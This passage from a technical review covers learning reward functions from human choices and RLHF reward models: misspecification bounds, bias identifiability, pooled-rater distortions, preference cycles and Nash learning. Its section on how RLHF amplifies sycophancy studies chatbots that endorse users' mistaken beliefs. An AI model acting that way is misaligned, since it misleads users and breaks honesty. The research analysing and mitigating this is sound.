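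The construction relies on a very peculiar bias in how people choose. For example, a learner might assume that people who want a cool room favour low settings on a heating dial that runs from 0 to 1. These people might also be drawn to a band at the very top, a millionth of the dial wide, and choose settings there a thousand times as often as the model predicts. They would still do so at most about once in a thousand tries, so the model is almost right. But if the learner's only observation falls in the band, it concludes that the person wants heat. The proof places a band like this around every action in the data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which seems right, since the bias has to coincide with exactly the actions the learner happened to see.

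They then exclude such quirks with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward weights. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. It then has at most one peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. Under this condition, the expected error satisfies

(distance between inferred and true weights)² ≤ (2 / c) · divergence

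The proof assumes unlimited data. The learner picks the weights that maximize the average log-probability of the person's choices under its model. The true weights give an average that is lower by at most the divergence D, because no model can have a higher average than the real choice probabilities do. If the true weights are a distance d from the learner's, the condition implies that their average is lower by at least c · d² / 2. So c · d² / 2 is at most D, which rearranges to the bound. This argument needs the condition only for the learner's model, which a designer can check, whereas Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person. The bound doesn't cover the sampling error that comes with limited data.

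How reassuring this is depends on c. For a choice between two options with β = 1, suppose the reward gap is between −3 and 3. Then c is 0.045, and a divergence of 0.01 allows the inferred gap to be off by up to 0.67. The real error may be smaller. For example, if the person picks an option 80% of the time when the model predicts 74%, the learner infers a gap of 1.39 instead of 1.05. But if the gap could be any size, c would be zero and the bound would not limit the error. This is because widening the gap hardly changes someone's choices once she nearly always picks the better option, so the curve goes flat.

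The condition also fails when an action gets less attractive as a weight grows and then more attractive again. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, the value of going up is θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, where θ is a weight. Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up therefore supports both low and high values of θ, and a slight change in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other.

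For particular biases, they also limit the divergence itself. If the person discounts by γ* and the learner assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ*)]

The limit shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it can be very large for patient people. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 400, which rules out almost nothing.

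The experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. In three gridworlds, simulated people were myopic or underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. In the game Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

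The researchers also collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways to reach the pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its error fell as the researchers moved its model of the pilot in steps from near-perfect towards the imitation policy. This was a fairly easy test because each intermediate model was a mixture that already contained the correct model, and real improvements in psychological models won't be made that way. The unknown reward was a single number in all these experiments, so none of them tested whether a learner can recover how people trade one thing off against another.

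### Which errors the inference can tolerate

Skalse and Abate give necessary and sufficient conditions for a wrong model to be harmless. Their strict test is whether the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Some technicalities aside, a model passes if the real person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward function that ranks policies the same way hers does.

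Very few errors in the choice model still let the learner get the ranking right. A change to the reward function that preserves the ranking either leaves a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour unchanged, as potential shaping does, or rescales the rewards, which is equivalent to changing β. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model can therefore tolerate only a wrong β, provided the inferred rewards can take any scale. With any other bias, there is some reward function for which the learner gets the ranking wrong. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors, except in trivial tasks.

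A wrong ranking might still be nearly right, so Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. A learner that is slightly wrong about γ, or about where actions lead, is still not guaranteed an error below 0.5, which is close to the distance between unrelated reward functions.

The walk to the station shows how such a small mistake can matter. The woman's γ is 0.5, and going via the café is worth 5 to her and going straight is worth 4. Suppose the learner knows her choice probabilities exactly but assumes that γ is 0.49. One reward function that fits them perfectly gives 99.08 for going to the café, −99.92 for staying there, −192 for going on to the station and 4 for going straight. With γ = 0.49, the café route is worth 99.08 − 0.49 · 192 = 5, which matches its true value to her. With her real γ of 0.5, it is worth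 only 3.08, so a robot that used this reward function with the correct γ would send her straight to the station.

However, a robot that also planned with 0.49 would still choose the café, because its mistakes cancel as long as her surroundings stay the same. The example also depends on rewards of almost 200. If all rewards were between −10 and 10, the learner's estimate of how much better the café route is would be off by at most 0.1 points.

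A similar caveat applies to their theorem that small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the reward. If β is 1 and A is worth 0.002 more than B, a person picks A 50.05% of the time. If A is worth 0.002 less, she picks it 49.95% of the time, so opposite reward functions produce almost identical behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof shows this problem only for reward functions under which a person is nearly indifferent between the options, and that a designer could exclude these in advance.

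They also criticise the more optimistic bound because reward functions with similar weights can lead to very different behaviour, several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds. These objections are fair, and the bound guarantees little for patient people anyway. But the negative theorems cover every possible reward function, including those with enormous rewards that cancel out. A designer has good reason to expect that a better model of people will lead to a better reward if the reward function is limited to a short list of features with sensible limits on their weights, but not if the learner can choose any reward function.

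### Can the learner work out the biases for itself?

A learner could try to infer a person's biases together with her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't do this from observation alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, but they assume in its favour that it already knows what she would do in every situation.

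Suppose she usually wins at chess. All of these pairs predict exactly the moves she makes:

| Her planner | Her reward function |
|---|---|
| Pursues what she wants, with some human weaknesses | Winning is good |
| Pursues the opposite of what she wants, with the same weaknesses | Losing is good |
| Makes these moves whatever she wants | Nothing matters |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 point for every move she in fact makes, 0 for any other |
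| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for every move she in fact makes, 0 for any other |

Every other reward function also fits the observed choices, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces those choices anyway. If a robot can't rule out any of these reward functions, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

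If the choice model is correct, observing a person in new environments can rule out reward functions that fit her choices in a single environment. That doesn't help here, because the pairs of choice model and reward function predict the same behavior in every environment.

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual advice is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument that this doesn't help runs as follows:

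1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a few instructions. A program for any pair that fits can therefore become a program for her behaviour with little added length.
2. Building the last three pairs in the table from her behaviour also takes only a few instructions.
3. It follows that no pair that fits can be much simpler than those three.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs, so the pair in which she wants to lose is about as simple as the one in which she wants to win.
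5. A pair that people would accept as a description of her real aims and weaknesses is more complex than the trivial ones.

They prove everything up to the fourth step, for programming languages in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character. The fifth step is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that a sensible pair has to describe biases in great numerical detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include such facts.

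They add that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds. Calling one pair "reasonable" therefore requires information that isn't in the behaviour. They also note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating aims from mistakes, which is suggestive but proves little.

Even without the conjecture, simplicity can't single out the right pair, because it doesn't rule out the reversed pair. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favors a wrong pair. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each added bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so a description of her biases that took 100 more bits than a trivial pair would be 2^100 times less probable. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, at least for the pair in which nothing matters to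 her.

The same ambiguity arises in physics, where a contrived split of observations into laws and starting conditions could fit as well as the accepted one. Two splits that predict the same observations are equally useful for prediction. But a robot discards the planner and pursues the reward function, so it needs the right reward function as well as accurate predictions. If it picks the reversed pair, in which a chess player wants to lose but always picks the worst moves for losing, it will help her lose even though it predicts her moves perfectly.

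### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People constantly infer each other's aims, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but it is too strong because it treats every bias as noise. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a much weaker assumption would be enough, with data supplying the rest.

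Examining how a person reaches a decision might help to identify their reward function. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think that the odds are in her favour. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his manner that he holds the better cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, or from Bob's behaviour and called when they were bad. Even then, we would have to trust that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it, and human brains have no labelled variables.

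Tasks with a known reward are a more practical source of information. We can pay the chess player for every win and watch what she does. If she plays to win, we can rule out the planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. If she plays differently when paid to lose, we can also rule out the planner that ignores its reward. This goes further than calibrating β on a known reward, because the learner fits a whole planner instead of one number. The method assumes that she is pursuing the payment. It also assumes that she plans the same way when nobody has told her what to want, which we cannot confirm by watching her.

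In *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. The learned planner started out as noisily rational and then adapted to fit systematically irrational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the work a promising first try, but say it assumes that the person is close to noisily rational and that the planner can be learned from labelled examples.

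Chan and colleagues describe the gains over assuming Boltzmann rationality as very limited, and report that Shah's team blamed the neural network, which was brittle compared with exact planning. Shah's team also concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. The exact calculations by Chan and colleagues suggest that a correct model of a bias would help a lot, so the difficulty lies in learning one.

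### People who are still learning

Some people choose poorly because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much she enjoys each film.

How much an observer can infer about a person's preferences depends on how she learns them. If the observer knows only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, it can do almost as well as she does by guessing that her favourite is whatever she chose last time. But it can't work out the rest of her preferences. If she watches a thriller every evening, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. Her regret is zero in both cases, so no method can distinguish them.

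The observer can learn more if she is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates and those estimates approach the truth quickly enough. It counts how often she has chosen each option and uses the choice formula to convert the frequencies into rewards. Suppose β is 1 and she will eventually pick thrillers over comedies 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. For the first 10 evenings, she doesn't know her own taste and picks each half the time. After 100 evenings, the observer would typically see 77% thrillers and infer a gap of 1.21. After 1,000 evenings, it would infer 1.37. Her early confusion affects the estimate less and less, and the paper proves a limit on the total error. The limit is weaker if she hardly ever picks some of the options, because a few choices give little information about how much she dislikes them.

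The results are theoretical, and the observer has to know β. A similar method might guarantee that the observer finds her best option, as opposed to estimating her rewards accurately on average, but in the Boltzmann case this is still a conjecture. The approach also depends on her eventually learning what she enjoys. If she settles into a habit of watching comedies she doesn't much enjoy, the observer will conclude that she prefers them, and her later choices will make it more certain of this.

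## Pooled choices from many people in language-model training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the choice set is the two responses to a prompt that a rater compares. The grounding is the text itself, because the text is the behaviour the developer wants to score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry reward model described earlier as standard. When developers train the chatbot to score highly on this reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model.

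This fit treats a thousand answers from a thousand people the same as a thousand answers from one person, so it assumes a single chooser with one reward function and one β. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this chooser a "mythical user".

The assumption is easier to defend if raters are meant to judge as someone else would. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. A developer who wants to know what users in general prefer can't remove disagreement by selecting raters this way.

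### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 3 units, 40% prefer B by 6, and all of them follow the choice formula with β = 1.

| Raters | Share | A's lead over B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 60% | 3 | 95.3% |
| Prefer B | 40% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.6 on average | 57.3% |

The fitted reward favours A by ln(0.573 / 0.427), or about 0.29, although B is worth 0.6 more to the average rater. More data won't help, since the fit is already perfect.

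Choice probabilities level off when preferences are strong, so if the minority preferred B by 60 units, A's fitted lead would fall only from 0.292 to 0.288. If everyone's preferences were a thirtieth as strong, raters would make more of the mistakes that reveal how strong their preferences are, and B would lead by 0.02 in the fitted reward, which matches the average.

The pooled answers also can't show that anything is wrong, because A would win just as often if every rater preferred it by 0.29. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, since someone who picked A once would pick it again 95% of the time in the divided group and 57% in the uniform one. The standard fit ignores which answers came from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires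 rankings of three or more responses.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which criterion she applied or a random error of judgement. The Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins when all pairs come up equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this still holds with hidden context, so the fit is equivalent to a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

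To see why, set the slope of the log-likelihood to zero. For every response a, this gives

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other responses b. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it really gets. Predicted wins increase with r(a), so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

The Borda count can rank one response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 55 times and C 55 times, for 110 wins. B beats A only 45 times but beats C all 100 times, so it receives the highest reward, with 145 wins. Without C in the data, A would come first.

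This also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 110 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C, and A, the response they wanted, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive is a well-known weakness of Borda voting.

In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it can leave low-income students without information they need to pay for college.

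Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, under mild conditions on the noise. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this ranking in general from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the grant example, the noise is not the same for every response, because income affects how students value one particular kind of response.

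### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible utilities for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response or that it rates differently on different criteria.

They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied. They then checked how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The cautious versions below score each response by the bottom 1% of its range.

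| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

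The method detected the hidden criterion. In its mean-and-variance version, the response explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The improvement on jailbreaks came from the caution, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Caution suits this case because one of the two criteria is about avoiding harm. It would also penalise a joke that half of people love and half dislike, which may not be what a developer wants. The experiment measured which responses the reward models scored higher and didn't use those models to train a chatbot.

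### When no single reward fits

Pooled choices can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, a result known as *Condorcet's paradox*. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows why no reward function can fit these win rates. The reward gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, but matching the win rates requires each gap to be ln 2, for a total of 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

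*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the ranking stays the same, but the preferences don't fit the model.

It is less clear how often cycles occur in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if raters' rankings are random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real rankings are far from random, because people mostly agree that a clear answer is better than gibberish. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) counted cycles in data from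 elections and joke ratings and found very few in most datasets.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that language models judging long answers violated transitivity in 4.7% to 15.3% of tests, but this is evidence about AI judges, not human raters. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) used cyclic test data built from existing ratings by switching criteria between pairs, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. This shows how a cycle could arise, but not that raters produce many of them.

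How much such conflicts affect a reward model depends on which responses it can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the model's avoidable prediction error into error from features that don't distinguish between different responses and error from preferences that no reward could fit. Richer features reduce the first but can increase the second. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features.

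The tradeoff is weaker than this suggests. A reward model with richer features can always produce the same scores as before without using the new features, so with unlimited data and an exact fit, adding features can't raise the total error. In the three-way cycle, the total error is the same whether or not the features can distinguish A from C, and only its label changes. If a medium number of features works best, the reason must be limited data, an imperfect fit or some restriction on the rewards.

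### Replacing the reward with a preference model

A *general preference model* takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring each one separately. Developers can then use *Nash learning from human feedback*, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes as a game between two policies. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-way cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time. In the Borda example, it picks A, which a majority prefers to both B and C.

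Nash learning doesn't solve the problem of a minority with strong preferences, though. If 60% of people mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, A still wins 57% of comparisons, so Nash learning always picks A too.

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad this can get. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1 and compare the best achievable average utility with what a method delivers for the least favourable population. If each user makes only one comparison, this ratio is at least

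(β / 2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

for every possible method. At β = 1, no method can guarantee more than 92% of the achievable average. At β = 5, the limit is 39%, because more reliable choosers reveal less about how much they care.

Nash learning reaches this limit when the chatbot can move away from the original model. For large β, RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β when the chatbot has to stay close to the original. This is a good theoretical argument for Nash learning, but it concerns the worst possible population and doesn't establish how much real users lose.

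General preference models have a weakness of their own. The simplest kind represents each response as an arrow on a plane, and an arrow beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle, but no fourth arrow can beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions helps, but that any fixed number still fails for some cycles. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

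log-odds of preferring a to b = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic term

All three kinds of model were trained on the same preference data and tested on RewardBench 2, which mostly requires picking the best of four responses. The table gives average accuracy. For the general and hybrid models, it shows the better of two sizes.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 55.93% | 70.10% |
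| General | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

On the larger language model, the general version had no advantage over a single reward. The hybrid gained 0.85 points, but some of that may be chance, because removing one of its constraints, which was supposed to help, raised another version's score by 0.58 points. When Huang and colleagues trained chatbots with the Gemma-based models, the hybrid won 46.8% of comparisons on a benchmark with an AI judge, against 40.9% for the single reward. The hybrid also used a new training algorithm there, which accounts for part of the difference.

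The case for replacing the reward currently rests more on theory than on evidence that raters' preferences are cyclic. Recording which rater gave each answer would probably help more, since it addresses disagreement directly, even without cycles.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

A chatbot is *sycophantic* if it endorses a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how raters' choices can make this worse. In an idealised version of training, the new chatbot produces each response with

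new probability ∝ original probability · exp(κ · reward)

where κ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 more than every correction. With κ = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, or 2.7, and the chatbot now agrees 54% of the time. A small tilt in the reward can therefore become a large change in behaviour. The change is small if the original chatbot almost always corrects the mistake.

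The tilt comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the average reward gap between the two groups equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing response. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 10% each win only 1%. Agreeing responses then win 54% of the time overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so mild training pressure would reduce sycophancy.

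If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fitted reward can favour one kind of response when the average log-odds of people's choices favour another. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. The average log-odds favour agreeing by 0.316, but the fitted reward favours correcting by 0.066. The choices contain a cycle in which b is chosen over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. The strong preference for b over d dominates the average log-odds, but the model can't fit a large lead for b over d without fitting the other pairs badly.

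Whether this reward contradicts the raters depends on how we summarise their choices. If we weight each response by how often the original chatbot produces it, raters prefer agreeing responses to corrections in only 48% of comparisons, and the fitted reward has the right sign by that measure. Shapira and colleagues prove that the sign will match the log-odds if the tilt is large enough relative to the model's prediction errors.

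To see how common the tilt is, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. They scored the responses with three public reward models, all trained on human preferences. For 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several new responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

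The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. They may also have responded partly to style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response. The sign test is more convincing than the exact percentage because it used responses that a different chatbot produced without those instructions.

Raters might favour responses that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. They also derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that is enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they leave testing the penalty to future work.

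### Whether raters have a stable preference to report

Some answers may not reflect any lasting preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. As in the kidney study, closer comparisons gave less stable answers, which fits the choice formula. People who pick their preferred response 80% of the time would give the same answer both times in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of repeated comparisons.

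Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object that the formula can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. These answers seem to do more than dilute the data, as purely random answers would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

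Inconsistent raters thus seem to lean in a particular direction, so adding more of them wouldn't average out the bias. But the result doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. They may hold different views from the raters who were removed, and with fewer votes per prompt, some verdicts would flip by chance.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators didn't notice when someone swapped their preferences, and that reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change on standard evaluation metrics.

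### What developers still use

The Bradley–Terry reward model remains the standard starting point. Zeng and colleagues present it as the basis of RLHF in their October 2026 tutorial, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) uses it for scoring, alongside a *generative* reward model that writes out a judgement. *RRC* (2026) trains both kinds of reward model on the same 40,500 human-labelled examples, so using a generative model doesn't by itself settle whose preferences the data contain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on how developers sample the comparisons and fit the model.

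Developers also apply the formula where nobody chose between the two options. *IdeaReward* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to 19,670 pairs of research ideas, with each pair ordered by peer reviews, citation counts or AI judges. In the citation data, a whole research community takes the place of the chooser, and the learned reward partly measures what gets cited.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple loss function as the practical reason for keeping the model. It advises developers not to read the scores as absolute utilities, and to check a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. In the example of a minority with strong preferences, the first two checks would find nothing wrong, because the model correctly predicts that A will win 57% of new comparisons. To discover that B is better on average, the developer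 would have to find out how much the other 43% of answers mattered to the people who gave them.
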